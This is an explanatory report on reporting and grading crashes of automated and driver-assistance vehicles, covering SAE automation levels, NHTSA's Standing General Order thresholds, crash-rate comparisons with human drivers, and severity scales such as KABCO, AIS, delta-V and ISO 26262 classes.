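# How to Report Crashes of Self-Driving and Driver-Assistance Systems: Severity Grades, Human-Driver Baselines and Collisions Avoided by Takeover

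## Background: automation levels, takeovers and crash rates

Crash reporting for automated vehicles means recording collisions of cars that software partly or fully drives, and publishing enough detail for outsiders to judge how safe the cars are. In the United States, much of the data comes from the Standing General Order, under which the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, requires named companies to report certain crashes. Companies also publish their own crash rates, usually next to a figure for human drivers. People can draw opposite conclusions from the same reports, mostly because they count different crashes or compare them with different driving.

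*Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research group, of crash reports that the robotaxi companies Waymo, Cruise and Zoox, along with other companies, filed from 2021 to 2024. After removing duplicates and keeping only crashes on public roads with the automation switched on, the researchers had 736 crashes. They judged that a reasonable person would have reported only 22% of these to the police. That 22% included 64 crashes of Waymo cars operating without a driver over about 50 million miles, which is 68% fewer per mile than human drivers had in the same places.

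If the 22% that IIHS gives for all companies together also held for Waymo's driverless crashes, the count without the filter would be about 290 instead of 64, and Waymo's crash rate would be roughly 45% above the human rate. That would be a bad comparison because the human rate covers crashes serious enough for a police report, while the company's reports in those years could include a car scraping its underside on the way into a parking lot. But the mistake is easy to make, since the reports and miles are real. The result also depends on the city. With the filter, Waymo's rate was 76% below the human rate in Phoenix, 35% below it in San Francisco and 4% above it in Austin, where the sample was small.

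### Who drives, who supervises and who is the fallback

To compare these crashes, readers need to know what the human in the car, if there was one, was supposed to be doing. The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), an engineering standard better known as J3016. It has six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5. Each level divides the driving task between a person and a system. This task includes steering, controlling speed, watching the road, responding to what happens there and planning manoeuvres, but not choosing the destination.

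The levels also depend on who or what acts as the fallback. When a system fails or reaches the limits of the conditions it can handle, the fallback must either keep driving or bring the car to a stable stop, which SAE International calls a "minimal risk condition".

| Level | Who drives | Who supervises | Who is the fallback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | The system steers and controls speed; the human does the rest, including much of the watching and responding | The human, at all times | The human |
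| 3 | The system, under stated conditions | Nobody, but a human must be ready to respond to a request or an obvious fault | The human |
| 4 | The system, under stated conditions | Nobody | The system |
| 5 | The system, wherever a typical skilled driver could drive | Nobody | The system |

Levels 3 and 4 differ in who performs the fallback. In one of the standard's examples, a Level 3 system driving in a freeway traffic jam reaches a crash scene and asks the human to take over, and the human steers around it. In another, a Level 4 car in a city centre has a system failure, so it turns on its hazard lights, pulls over to the shoulder, parks and summons help, while anyone inside remains a passenger. The standard classes Levels 3 to 5 as automated driving systems (ADS), while a Level 2 system only supports a driver. According to IIHS, Level 3 vehicles are very rare and Level 5 vehicles do not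 yet exist, so most arguments about crash data concern Levels 2 and 4.

Under Section 8.2 of the standard, automation levels are "assigned, rather than measured", and SAE International adds that no practical set of tests could conclusively verify a feature's level. The manufacturer assigns the level to express how it intends the person and the system to share the work. A person who falls asleep at the wheel of a Level 3 car is therefore still its fallback, and a Level 5 feature does not drop to Level 4 because there is one road it cannot handle. The standard does not treat Level 4 as "better" than Level 2, and it does not allow a "Level 2.5".

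Two cars that a bystander might not tell apart can be subject to different crash-reporting rules. One is a prototype robotaxi with an employee at the wheel, and the other is a customer's car that drives the same streets while its owner watches. If the prototype's maker intends to produce a Level 4 system, the prototype is already Level 4, and SAE International says it is incorrect to call it Level 2 merely because a test driver supervises it. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) likewise treats such a prototype as an ADS, "regardless of the presence of a safety operator". The customer's car is Level 2, and a narrower set of its crashes is reportable.

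Tesla relies on the same section of the standard in *Article 39*, its dashboard of evidence for European approval of Full Self-Driving (Supervised). The company states that the system's Level 2 classification reflects the intended division of responsibility, not its technological capability. This is a correct reading of J3016. It also means that a system's level, whether 2 or 4, is not evidence of how sophisticated it is or how well it drives.

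*Unsafe At Any Level* (2020), an early criticism of the automation levels, argues that the levels give drivers more vehicle states to keep track of, and more uncertain ones, particularly since a single car can offer several features at different levels. NHTSA also acknowledges on its public page for the crash data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, that some companies labelled Level 2 systems as ADS, and ADS as Level 2, under earlier versions of the order.

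### Where the system works, and how humans step in

An operational design domain is the set of conditions in which a system is designed to work. It may specify places, types of road, speeds, weather or hours of the day. One example in J3016 is a vehicle that runs only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 mph. Its crash rate might be very low, but that would be little evidence of how safely it would drive in San Francisco at rush hour.

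A takeover is the moment when a human ends automated driving and takes control of the vehicle. Official reports call it a disengagement. A Level 2 system must give up control as soon as the driver wants it to. At Level 3, the takeover may also follow a request from the system, which can keep driving for at least several seconds after the request. A Level 4 system may delay the handover, for example in the middle of a tight curve. A driver may take over because a collision is a second away or just to choose a different parking space, so the number of takeovers does not equal the number of near-crashes.

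A safety operator supervises an ADS during road tests and intervenes when necessary. The operator's presence changes what a crash record measures. In the IIHS study, Waymo vehicles had 89 police-reportable crashes, 25 of them during supervised use of the automation. A measure of how the cars perform by themselves has to exclude those 25 crashes and the miles driven under supervision.

Remote assistance is advice or information that a person elsewhere gives a driverless car when it meets a situation it cannot manage. For example, if a car stops for an object in its lane, a remote assistant might look through the car's cameras, see that the object is an empty bag, and tell the car to proceed. The system still does all the driving. If the assistant steers or brakes in real time, SAE International calls this remote driving, which does not count as driving automation. So a mile driven with nobody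 in the driver's seat can still involve some human judgement.

### Crash rates

A crash rate is a simple fraction:

**crash rate = number of crashes at a stated severity ÷ exposure**

A crash rate is the number of crashes divided by exposure, the amount of driving in which crashes could have occurred. It is usually given per million miles. A crash count alone is of little use, because a growing fleet may have more crashes every year even while its driving improves.

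A crash rate can change a lot depending on which crashes and which miles are counted, as an invented example shows. A company's cars drive 2 million miles in a year and have 12 collisions, three of them serious enough for a police report. A safety operator is at the wheel for 1.5 million of those miles, and the other 500,000 are driverless. Two of the three serious crashes happen during the driverless miles. Human drivers in the area have 3 police-reported crashes per million miles across all roads, but 1 per million on freeways.

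| What is in the count | Miles | Fleet's rate per million miles | Human rate per million miles | Apparent verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 12 contacts | 2 million | 6.0 | 3.0 (all roads) | Twice as bad as people |
| 3 police-reportable crashes | 2 million | 1.5 | 3.0 (all roads) | Twice as good as people |
| 2 police-reportable driverless crashes | 0.5 million | 4.0 | 3.0 (all roads) | A third worse than people |
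| 3 police-reportable crashes, if all the driving was on freeways | 2 million | 1.5 | 1.0 (freeways) | Half as bad again as people |

The arithmetic is correct in every case. Comparing all 12 contacts with police-reported crashes is unfair to the company, for the same reason that skipping the filter was unfair to Waymo. Counting only the three serious crashes fixes this, but it mixes supervised miles with driverless ones. A passenger in a robotaxi with no one in the driver's seat would care about the driverless rate, but that rate is based on only two crashes. With one fewer, it would be 2.0 per million miles, well below the human rate. Dividing the two driverless crashes by all 2 million miles would be wrong, because that total includes supervised miles, and it would give a misleadingly low rate of 1.0.

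The choice of severity changes the result so much because slight contacts are common. Waymo estimates that in 41% of its reported collisions, excluding those with pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists, every vehicle's velocity changed by less than 1 mph.

The denominator of a crash rate is often harder to get than the crash count. NHTSA does not require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel, so the federal counts include no exposure data. Waymo publishes its driverless mileage voluntarily, and IIHS could not calculate a crash rate for any other company in its study.

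Even when the mileage is known, the driving conditions may not be. Tesla sorts its fleet's mileage by class of road, but it acknowledges that its fleet-wide studies cannot control for traffic density, weather, time of day or the complexity of driving situations. These conditions may influence when drivers turn the system on. If drivers mostly use it on easy stretches and drive the difficult ones themselves, the system will have a lower crash rate than manual driving even if it drives no better. The bias could also run the other way if drivers use the system for tedious stop-and-go traffic, where minor collisions are common.

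### Finding defects, comparing with people, removing the driver

People want crash data for at least three purposes, and the purposes call for different data.

NHTSA collects its reports to find defects, and a single crash may be enough to reveal one. If a car fails to recognise some type of barrier and drives into it, investigators want to know within days and don't need the fleet's total mileage at that stage. In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice about renewing the reporting programme, NHTSA describes the order as an "early-warning mechanism" and says it is not currently a programme for "apples-to-apples" comparison of technologies. The agency declined to add mileage to the reports, saying that this would change their focus and burden and that it can request mileage once it investigates. Companies must also report on the basis of unverified allegations, because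 waiting for verification would delay the warning.

These choices are sensible for finding defects, but they make it hard to compare a system with human drivers. That comparison requires the same kind of crash, known mileage and roads of similar difficulty for both. Reporting must also be about equally complete, which is not guaranteed in the federal data. A manufacturer whose cars transmit crash data automatically will learn of crashes that another manufacturer hears about only if the owner calls, and NHTSA warns that the first may report more crashes for this reason alone. The agency has also stopped requiring reports of many minor incidents in which another vehicle hit the automated one, because they seldom help an investigation, so researchers can no longer get a complete count of minor contacts from these reports. IIHS president David Harkey concluded that the present system "isn't good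 enough" for continuous monitoring as driverless fleets expand.

A good comparison with human drivers doesn't remove the need to look for defects, either. A fleet could have far fewer crashes than human drivers and still fail every time it met a horse-drawn cart, for example. Such encounters are too rare to change the average much, but regulators would still want the company to fix the defect.

Past crashes can help show whether a system is ready to drive with nobody at the wheel, but they do not settle the question, because it concerns future driving. Although Waymo has a large driverless record, it describes its crash statistics as "retrospective validation" and evaluates readiness through a separate safety case, which is a structured, evidence-based argument that the system is safe enough to deploy.

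When a company has only supervised miles, a low crash rate may mean that the system seldom makes dangerous mistakes, or that the human catches them. Tesla attributes its low collision rates to the whole arrangement, including the driver's ability to take over and the monitoring that keeps the driver attentive, and it objects to judging safety by the system's manoeuvres alone. This is a fair way to assess a product that always has a supervisor, but it means that the collision rate cannot predict how the system would perform without one. Suppose supervised cars have 1 crash and 100 takeovers in a million miles. The system alone would have had about 2 crashes if one of those takeovers prevented a crash, and about 31 if thirty of them did, but the company's published crash rate would be the same.

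## What companies must report today

The public federal crash files contain only the collisions that the Standing General Order requires companies to report. NHTSA first issued the order in June 2021 and has amended it three times. The current version took effect on 16 June 2025. It applies only to the companies on an attached list, which includes carmakers, robotaxi operators and suppliers of automation software. Car owners and dealers have no duties under it. A listed company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks civil penalties of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

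### What makes an incident reportable

The order covers crashes on publicly accessible roads in the United States. NHTSA defines a crash as any physical impact between a vehicle and another road user or property that results, or allegedly results, in property damage, injury or death. Contact that leaves no mark and hurts nobody is therefore not a crash. An automated car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything. For example, when a robotaxi brakes for no reason and the car behind it swerves into a lamp post, the robotaxi is involved if its braking contributed to the impact, or allegedly did.

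The second condition is that the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. A company therefore can't leave out a crash because the driver took over, or the system gave up control, two seconds before the impact. Attempts to switch the system on also count, even if the car rejected them. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), the May notice about renewing the programme, justifies the 30 seconds as an allowance for the handoff between car and driver and for "mode confusion", in which a driver is mistaken about whether they or the car is driving.

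Such a long window takes in crashes the system had little to do with. A crash will appear in the files if an airbag deploys, even if the driver turned the system off at the end of a freeway and ran a red light 25 seconds later. The number of crashes with the system "engaged" therefore can't be read as the number it caused, and the order does not require companies to identify which crashes the system caused.

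Finally, the company must have notice of the crash. Notice can come from the car's data link, a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The deadlines run from the day the company learns of the crash, so if it first learns of a November collision from a lawyer's letter in March, they run from the day in March when it learned of the collision.

Early reports often lack details, and companies have only a limited duty to fill the gaps. A company must update a five-day report by the 15th of the following month if it receives materially new information about certain items, including the highest severity alleged. According to NHTSA's data page, however, the company doesn't have to seek out that information. The agency expects updates to about 9% of the five-day reports on Level 2 cars and 4% of those on ADS vehicles. If a person dies in hospital three weeks after a crash and nobody tells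 the manufacturer, the public file may still show an injury.

### Five days, a month or never

Once a crash meets these conditions, its outcome determines whether and how quickly the company must report it. Companies must report crashes with the most serious outcomes within five calendar days. Less serious ADS crashes go into a monthly report, due by the 15th of the month after the company learned of them. Level 2 systems have no monthly reporting requirement. Each row in the table applies only if none of the outcomes in the rows above it occurred.

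| Outcome of the crash | ADS | Level 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Someone dies | Five days | Five days |
| Someone goes to hospital for treatment, by ambulance or other transport | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle strikes a vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| An airbag deploys | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle needs a tow | Five days | Never |
| Property damage of more than $1,000 | Monthly | Never |
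| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | Monthly | Never |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle hit the automated car | Never | Never |

The five-day outcomes can involve anyone in the crash. An airbag deployment in the other car or an injury to someone in a third vehicle is enough. A "vulnerable road user" is anyone who is not inside a motor vehicle with more than three wheels, which includes motorcyclists and people riding on tractors as well as pedestrians, cyclists and wheelchair users.

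Manufacturers do not have to report a Level 2 crash that only damages property unless an airbag deploys, however expensive the damage is and even if the cars are towed. NHTSA justifies its stricter rules for ADS by noting that these systems do all the driving. This is a reasonable way to allocate investigators' time, but it means the federal data cannot support comparisons of minor crashes between robotaxis and driver-assistance systems, because the minor driver-assistance crashes are missing.

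Companies also don't have to report some crashes that cause injuries, because the order's injury test is whether someone was taken to a hospital. If a driver runs into the back of a robotaxi, does $800 of damage and leaves a passenger with a sore neck, the crash is not reportable as long as the passenger goes home instead of to a hospital. In a Level 2 car, a crash causing the same injury would not have to be reported at any level of damage, unless an airbag deployed. Police officers apply a different injury test when they fill in crash reports.

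### Three invented crashes

Suppose a robotaxi has pulled over to wait for a passenger, with its automation still on, and a passing delivery van scrapes its door. Nobody is hurt, and the repair will cost about $600. The impact and damage make this a crash, and the system was engaged. But the company has nothing to report, because none of the five-day outcomes occurred, the damage is below $1,000, a second vehicle was involved, and the robotaxi did not hit anything. If the repair estimate were $1,400, the crash would go into the monthly report. If the van needed a tow, the company would have five days to report the crash. If the robotaxi's automation had been off for the previous hour, the order would not cover the crash, whatever the damage.

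Later the same robotaxi turns too tightly and clips a bollard, which costs $200 to repaint. That is a third of the damage the van did, but the company must report the collision because the $1,000 threshold doesn't apply when a car hits an object or crashes alone. If the company learns of the collision on 3 September, the report is due on 15 October. The car's failure to avoid the bollard may indicate a software defect.

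In the third case, a privately owned car with a Level 2 system steering and controlling its speed fails to slow for a queue and dents the car in front. Repairs to the two cars cost $4,000. No airbag deploys, and both drivers go home. The manufacturer does not have to report the crash, although it is the most expensive of the three and arguably the most informative about the software. It would not have to report if the driver had braked at the last moment, either. If the other driver went to hospital for treatment, the manufacturer would have to report the crash within five days of learning about it. If the car had been a prototype robotaxi with a safety operator at the wheel, the dent alone would have been enough to require the company to include the crash in a monthly report.

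### What changed in June 2025

The thresholds in the table are recent, which affects comparisons of reports over time. Under NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), in effect from May 2023, companies had one day to report a death, a hospital trip or a crash involving a vulnerable road user, and had to send an update on the tenth day. They also had to report every ADS crash, however small, and file a monthly report even when they had no crashes. *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles* (2025), by the law firm Sidley Austin, sets out the differences. It gives an example, much like the scraped robotaxi, of a crash that no longer has to be reported, in which another vehicle hits an ADS car and does less than $1,000 of damage.

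Under the current text, a tow-away makes a crash reportable only if the reporting company's vehicle has an ADS, so Level 2 crashes whose most serious consequence was a tow stopped appearing in the data in June 2025. Sidley also writes that the duty to report tow-aways did not change, but that is true only for ADS vehicles.

NHTSA also changed the rules to reduce duplicate reports. When two companies share responsibility for a vehicle, for example because one built the car and the other the software, only one now has to report a crash, unless the other has materially different information. Each of these amendments lowers the number of reports without making any car safer. If a chart of crash reports from 2024 to 2026 shows a drop in mid-2025, the drop is little evidence of a change in driving unless the chart's author applied the newer thresholds to the older crashes. NHTSA publishes the earlier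 reports in a separate archive, which makes the break in the data visible.

### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month as spreadsheets, one for ADS, one for Level 2 and one for crashes in which the company did not identify which type of system was engaged. Each row includes the company, the make and model, the month, the type of road and what the vehicle hit. The agency hides the exact date and the last six digits of the vehicle's identification number to protect privacy.

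Companies can ask NHTSA to treat three items as confidential business information:

- the name or version of the automation feature;
- whether the car was inside its operational design domain;
- the narrative, a free-text account of what happened.

To withhold the first or second, a company ticks a box on the form. In the narrative, it must put brackets around the specific words it considers confidential, and NHTSA asks companies to keep such claims narrow. The company must also send the agency's lawyers a letter supporting its claim. If the claim is properly filed, the information stays out of public view until NHTSA's chief counsel rules on it.

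The narrative is the most useful of the three items. The other fields can show that a robotaxi and a car collided at an intersection, but usually not which of them ran the light. Tesla has used the option most conspicuously. In the public files for 2025, its narratives were routinely blacked out, while Waymo's were readable. Outsiders could therefore check Waymo's account of a crash against other evidence, but not Tesla's. The redactions don't mean that Tesla's crashes were worse or that it broke a rule.

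Withholding information can also affect crash counts. NHTSA leaves a report out of its charts if the type of system engaged is listed as "Unknown, see Narrative". If the company has claimed the relevant part of the narrative as confidential, readers cannot tell which category the crash belongs in.

Several organisations commented on the publication of the data when NHTSA invited comments on renewing the programme, including the independent US consumer organisation Consumer Reports (2026), IIHS and the transport departments of Virginia and Texas. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from giving confidential material to third parties, including state governments. A state that wants to know why a robotaxi crashed on its streets therefore has to use the same redacted spreadsheet as everyone else or ask the company. NHTSA promised to keep reviewing what companies mark as confidential and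 to consider better ways of presenting the data.

The agency also rejected proposals for independent verification of the reports. It compares them with police reports, news stories and consumer complaints to find crashes that companies should have reported. These checks are more likely to find a fatal collision than a minor one, such as a car clipping a bollard, so the agency relies more on the companies themselves to include small ADS crashes in their monthly reports.

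### How many reports to expect

In the May 2026 notice, NHTSA estimates that companies will report 3,704 Level 2 crashes and 5,425 ADS crashes a year. On a quick reading, robotaxis and other ADS vehicles seem to have more crashes than all vehicles using driver assistance, even though millions of cars have Level 2 systems.

The thresholds explain a good part of this. Of the 5,425 ADS reports, NHTSA expects 2,615 to be monthly reports of less serious crashes, a category that doesn't exist for Level 2. That leaves 2,810 five-day ADS reports against 3,704 for Level 2, and the ADS figure still includes crashes that qualify only because a vehicle needed a tow. Robotaxi operators also learn about their fleets' crashes more reliably than the makers of privately owned cars learn about theirs.

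The order collects neither mileage nor fleet size, so even a perfectly matched pair of counts would not yield crash rates. NHTSA uses the estimates to work out how much effort the reporting takes. It assumes two hours per report and arrives at 19,208 hours and about $2.4 million in labour a year, or roughly $22,000 for each of the 110 companies it expects the order to cover. It estimated 31,319 hours for the earlier version.

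One crash can produce several reports. Updates bring the expected total to 9,574 submissions a year, and two companies with different information may still report the same collision. The spreadsheets have a "Same Incident ID" field for grouping such reports, but it can fail when a vehicle's identification number is missing or wrong. Counting rows, or trusting the field without checking, therefore risks counting some crashes twice.

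### Is the order still in force?

The order runs from 24 April 2025 to April 2028. It also needs approval, with a separate expiry date, from the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), part of the White House. The Paperwork Reduction Act requires federal agencies to get this approval before they collect information of this kind from the public. Nobody has to respond to a collection that lacks a valid OMB number.

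The OMB last approved the crash reports on 6 March 2023, for three years. On 4 March 2026, NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) described the programme as "currently approved" and announced that the agency would seek an extension. By 26 May, the agency was asking for the "reinstatement" of a "previously approved" collection, which suggests that the approval had lapsed in between.

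A lapse doesn't repeal the order, but it could give a company that failed to report a crash during the gap a defence against penalties. There is no sign that reporting stopped, and NHTSA's public files run without a break to 15 May 2026. It is unclear whether the OMB has since granted the reinstatement. Most of the fourteen comments on the request supported keeping the programme but proposed changes to it, and NHTSA decided to leave the order as it was. One commenter wanted to drop Level 2 systems, but NHTSA refused, saying that the Level 2 reports had informed numerous investigations.

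A regulation would be a more secure basis for reporting than the current order, which expires and covers only listed companies. NHTSA has been planning one since at least 2025, under the regulation identifier number (RIN) 2127-AM63. When the plan first appeared, Sidley noted that the rule would largely copy the order into regulation but might also widen the reporting duties. As of July 2026, the rule was still only an item on the government's agenda, according to Sidley's *The Department of Transportation's 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026). Until NHTSA publishes a proposal, it is unclear whether the rule would keep the thresholds in the table.

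The same agenda contains another planned rule that is easy to confuse with this one. The Office of Management and Budget lists it as "Automated Driving Systems (ADS) Performance Assessment". It concerns tests of how well an ADS drives and metrics for tracking safety outcomes. NHTSA is at the earliest stage of writing it, with a first request for public comment due in October 2026, but it could eventually matter more to comparisons with human drivers than the crash-reporting rule.

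### California, the United Nations and the European Union

California has long required companies to report mileage and takeovers, which the federal order omits. Under the testing rules that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles applied through 2025, companies reported each year the miles their test vehicles had driven in autonomous mode and their disengagements. They also had ten days to report any collision of a test vehicle that caused property damage, injury or death. There was no $1,000 threshold, so if the scraped robotaxi had been on a test drive in San Francisco, the state could have received a report that NHTSA did not.

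The state counts a disengagement only when the technology failed or safe operation required the test driver to take control at once. Taking over to choose a different parking space would not count. The company decides which takeovers were necessary for safety, which is one reason the counts are a poor measure of progress. The rules also applied only to testing, not to customers' Level 2 cars, so they did not cover the dent in the third example. In April 2025 the department proposed replacing much of this reporting with more frequent data on events such as system failures, stranded vehicles and hard braking, so California figures from 2026 onwards may follow different definitions from earlier ones.

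NHTSA says one aim of its policy on automated vehicles is to replace "an onerous patchwork" of state laws, and it encourages states to align their reporting with the federal order. If states did so completely, researchers would have one set of definitions but would lose the states' mileage data.

In Europe, a manufacturer must obtain approval before it sells a system and must then report to the authority that granted it. UN Regulation No. 171, which covers Level 2 driver-assistance systems, requires the manufacturer to monitor its system in use, notify the authority of safety-critical occurrences it learns about, and report at least once a year on how the system is operating. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers fully automated vehicles, likewise requires prompt reports of serious occurrences and regular reports on performance in service.

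This arrangement gives a European authority periodic reports on a system's performance, which NHTSA's order does not provide, as well as reports of individual crashes. But neither regulation creates a public, downloadable file of crashes like the American one. A separate UN regulation for automated driving systems was still a draft in early 2026. According to a notice published then in the Federal Register, the US government's official journal, a UN working party was expected to review and endorse the draft that spring.

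## Grading crashes by severity, from minor contact to death

The federal reporting thresholds combine several kinds of severity. They cover effects on people, such as a trip to hospital, and effects on vehicles, such as an airbag deployment, but neither event directly measures how hard the impact was. Safety researchers also grade crashes by the probability that a similar impact would injure someone, whether or not anyone was hurt.

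An invented crash illustrates the differences. A robotaxi has stopped partway through a turn when a car of the same weight hits it squarely in the right side at 24 mph. The two cars slide on together at 12 mph. The robotaxi's only passenger, belted in the front right seat, tells a police officer that her hip hurts, but she has no visible injury. The next day a hospital scan shows a fractured pelvis. The front airbags fire in the striking car, whose belted driver is alone and unhurt. No airbag fires in the robotaxi. Both cars need a tow, and the repairs cost $14,000.

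### What happened to the people and the cars

US police officers grade injuries on the KABCO scale, giving each person in a crash one of five letters:

- K: killed, which normally includes anyone who dies within 30 days;
- A: a suspected serious injury, such as a broken limb or loss of consciousness;
- B: a minor but visible injury, such as a bruise or a small cut;
- C: a possible injury, such as a complaint of pain;
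- O: no apparent injury.

Police use KABCO everywhere, so it provides data on human drivers for almost any American city. A weakness is that the officer who assigns the grade isn't a doctor and sees people only at the roadside. The passenger in the example would get a C.

The Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS) requires a medical diagnosis. It rates each injury as minor (1), moderate (2), serious (3), severe (4), critical (5) or untreatable (6). A person's highest rating is their maximum AIS, or MAIS. A fractured pelvis typically rates at least 2, so the passenger is MAIS 2 if her fracture is simple. A simple broken forearm also usually rates 2, or moderate, although a police officer would mark it as an A, or serious. Because "serious" means different things on the two scales, a company that publishes a rate of "serious injuries" has to name the scale.

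The federal crash form has its own severity categories. Since June 2025, companies choose between fatal, serious, moderate, minor and no reported injury, and state whether the injury required hospital care. For its "serious injury or worse" category, Waymo requests the police report and looks for an A or a K instead of relying on the federal field, according to the release notes for its safety data (Waymo, 2025). It does this because the figures for human drivers also come from police reports. When it can't get the police report in time, it marks the crash as "unknown".

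Vehicle damage is easier to establish than injury, but it is a rougher guide to danger. Whether an airbag fires depends on the direction of the impact and the manufacturer's settings. Whether a car is towed can depend on its type, since a person may drive home with a broken headlight, but a robotaxi with a broken sensor may have to wait for a truck. The same scrape also costs more to repair on a car with a lidar unit in its bumper. Some companies use their own labels, such as Tesla's "major" and "minor" collisions, which readers must translate into one of these schemes before making comparisons.

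### How hard the impact was

Delta-V is the change in a vehicle's velocity during the collision. If two cars collide and then move together, a simplified formula gives the delta-V of the first:

**delta-V of car 1 = mass of car 2 ÷ (mass of car 1 + mass of car 2) × closing speed**

The cars in the example have equal mass, so each car's delta-V is half of 24 mph, or 12 mph. If the striking vehicle were a truck twice as heavy as the robotaxi, the robotaxi's delta-V would be 16 mph and the truck's 8 mph. The phrase "a 12 mph side impact" is ambiguous because 12 mph could be the delta-V or the striking car's speed. If it were the striking car's speed, the delta-V would be 6 mph and the crash would be much milder.

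The direction of a vehicle's velocity matters a great deal in side impacts. *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving* (2021), a review of ways to measure dangerous traffic situations, gives the mass formula above and a basic formula that subtracts a vehicle's speed before the collision from its speed afterwards. If a car travelling forwards at 30 mph is knocked sideways at 12 mph and keeps its forward speed, its overall speed rises only to about 32 mph, so the basic formula gives a change of about 2 mph. *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* (2019) defines delta-V as the size of the difference between the two velocity vectors. This gives 12 mph, which is the relevant figure for the person sitting by the door.

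Delta-V is also the wrong measure of severity for crashes with pedestrians. By the mass formula, a 2,300 kg car that hits a 75 kg pedestrian at 24 mph changes its velocity by less than 1 mph, even though the pedestrian may die. For this reason, Waymo leaves pedestrians, cyclists and motorcyclists out of its figures for crashes with a delta-V below 1 mph.

Crash investigators can read delta-V from a car's event data recorder or estimate it from the damage. Waymo calculates it with a collision model, using measurements from its cars' sensors. Nobody estimates delta-V for most crashes of human-driven cars, and even crash investigators' files often lack it.

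### Turning an impact into a probability of injury

An injury-risk function converts the physics of an impact into the probability of an injury at or above a given level. Researchers usually fit one by logistic regression, a method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no outcome from past cases:

**probability of injury = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a + b × delta-V))**

The constants *a* and *b* are estimated from crashes with known delta-V and injuries. *MAIS(05/08) Injury Probability Curves as Functions of Delta V* (Wang, NHTSA, 2022) fits such curves to crashes from 2010 to 2015. For a moderate or worse injury (MAIS 2+) in all types of crash, *a* is −5.1331 and *b* is 0.1479, with delta-V in mph. At 12 mph, *a* + 12*b* is about −3.36, which gives a probability of 3.4%. At the same delta-V, the corresponding curves give a 40% chance of any injury and a 0.7% chance of a serious or worse one (MAIS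 3+).

These figures are averages over all directions of impact. At the same 12 mph, Wang's formulas give a 3.8% chance of MAIS 2+ in a frontal crash and 1.2% in a rear-end crash. Wang gives no separate curve for side impacts, where only a door separates the occupant from the other car.

The National Academies' *Analyze IAD for Side Crashes* fills that gap with a formula that accounts for sideways delta-V, belt use and whether the occupant sits on the struck side. For a belted person at 12 mph, the probability of MAIS 2+ is about 14% on the near side and 3% on the far side. Without a belt, the near-side figure is about 68%. The passenger's risk in the invented crash is around four times the all-crash curve's estimate because she was sitting on the right, the side the car hit.

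Those percentages are less certain than they look. The side-impact formula is based on 183 sampled occupants, few of them injured. It estimates that being on the near side multiplies the odds of injury by about five, but the published standard error gives a range of roughly 1.4 to 18. When the researchers tested the formula on another 101 occupants, using the cut-off that had worked best in the first sample, it identified none of the injured people. The formula can show that the side of the car matters a lot, but it can't reliably distinguish a 14% risk from a 10% one.

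The type of victim matters even more. An old rule of thumb, reproduced in *Criticality Metrics for Automated Driving*, estimates the risk of death in a collision between two vehicles as (delta-V / 71 mph)⁴. At 12 mph that is about 0.08%, close to the 0.09% from Wang's curve. For pedestrians, *Imminent Collision Mitigation with Reinforcement Learning and Vision* estimates the risk from the car's impact speed, using a formula based on German crash data. With speed in kilometres per hour, as in the original German work, the formula gives about 3% at 24 mph. So if the striking car had hit a pedestrian instead of the robotaxi, the risk of death would have been nearly forty times as high. Motorcyclists need a separate model, and *A mechanistic approach to modeling omnidirectional motorcyclist injury risk*, by Schubert, Campolettano and colleagues, provides one for collisions with passenger vehicles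 from any direction.

A crash usually puts more than one person at risk. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) combines the injury probabilities for two vehicles into the chance that at least one person is injured. It assumes that, for a given impact, one injury doesn't make the other more likely. With a 14% chance of injury for the robotaxi's passenger and 3.8% for the other driver, the combined chance is 1 − (0.86 × 0.962), or about 17%. This figure is approximate, partly because the two formulas use different editions of the AIS.

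### The S0 to S3 classes

ISO 26262, the car industry's standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems, has four severity classes. S0 means no injuries. *Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (2020) lists S1 as light and moderate injuries, S2 as severe and life-threatening injuries with survival probable, and S3 as life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain. Before a car goes on sale, engineers rate each hazard by its severity class, how often the situation arises, and how easily a driver could control it.

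The classes can also be used to grade crashes after the fact. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) grades 47 actual and simulated contacts, using each vehicle's delta-V and the direction of force. It puts a contact in S1 if the chance of an injury of AIS 1 or worse was at least 10%. An annex to the standard suggests the same 10% threshold for the higher classes, applied to injuries of AIS 3 or worse for S2 and AIS 5 or worse for S3.

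The invented crash is S1 by those thresholds, as are almost all other crashes. On Wang's all-crash curves, the chance of MAIS 3+ reaches 10% only at a delta-V of about 29 mph. A 12 mph impact and a 28 mph impact would therefore both be S1, although the second is about twelve times as likely to cause a serious injury. Schwall and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting S1 according to whether an airbag deployed in any vehicle or, in a simulation, would have been expected to deploy. They expected front airbags to deploy at a delta-V of 10 mph or more.

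The boundary between S0 and S1 is also a problem, because Wang's curve gives a 20% chance of some injury even at a delta-V of zero, which would make every bumper contact S1. Wang's data came only from crashes in which at least one vehicle needed a tow, and Wang warns against applying the curves to very different crashes. Separating S0 from S1 requires data on mild impacts.

### One crash, several grades

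| Scheme | What it needs | Grade of the invented crash |
|---|---|---|
| KABCO | An officer's judgement at the scene | C, possible injury |
| AIS | A medical diagnosis | MAIS 2, moderate |
| Airbag in any vehicle | Vehicle data or inspection | Yes |
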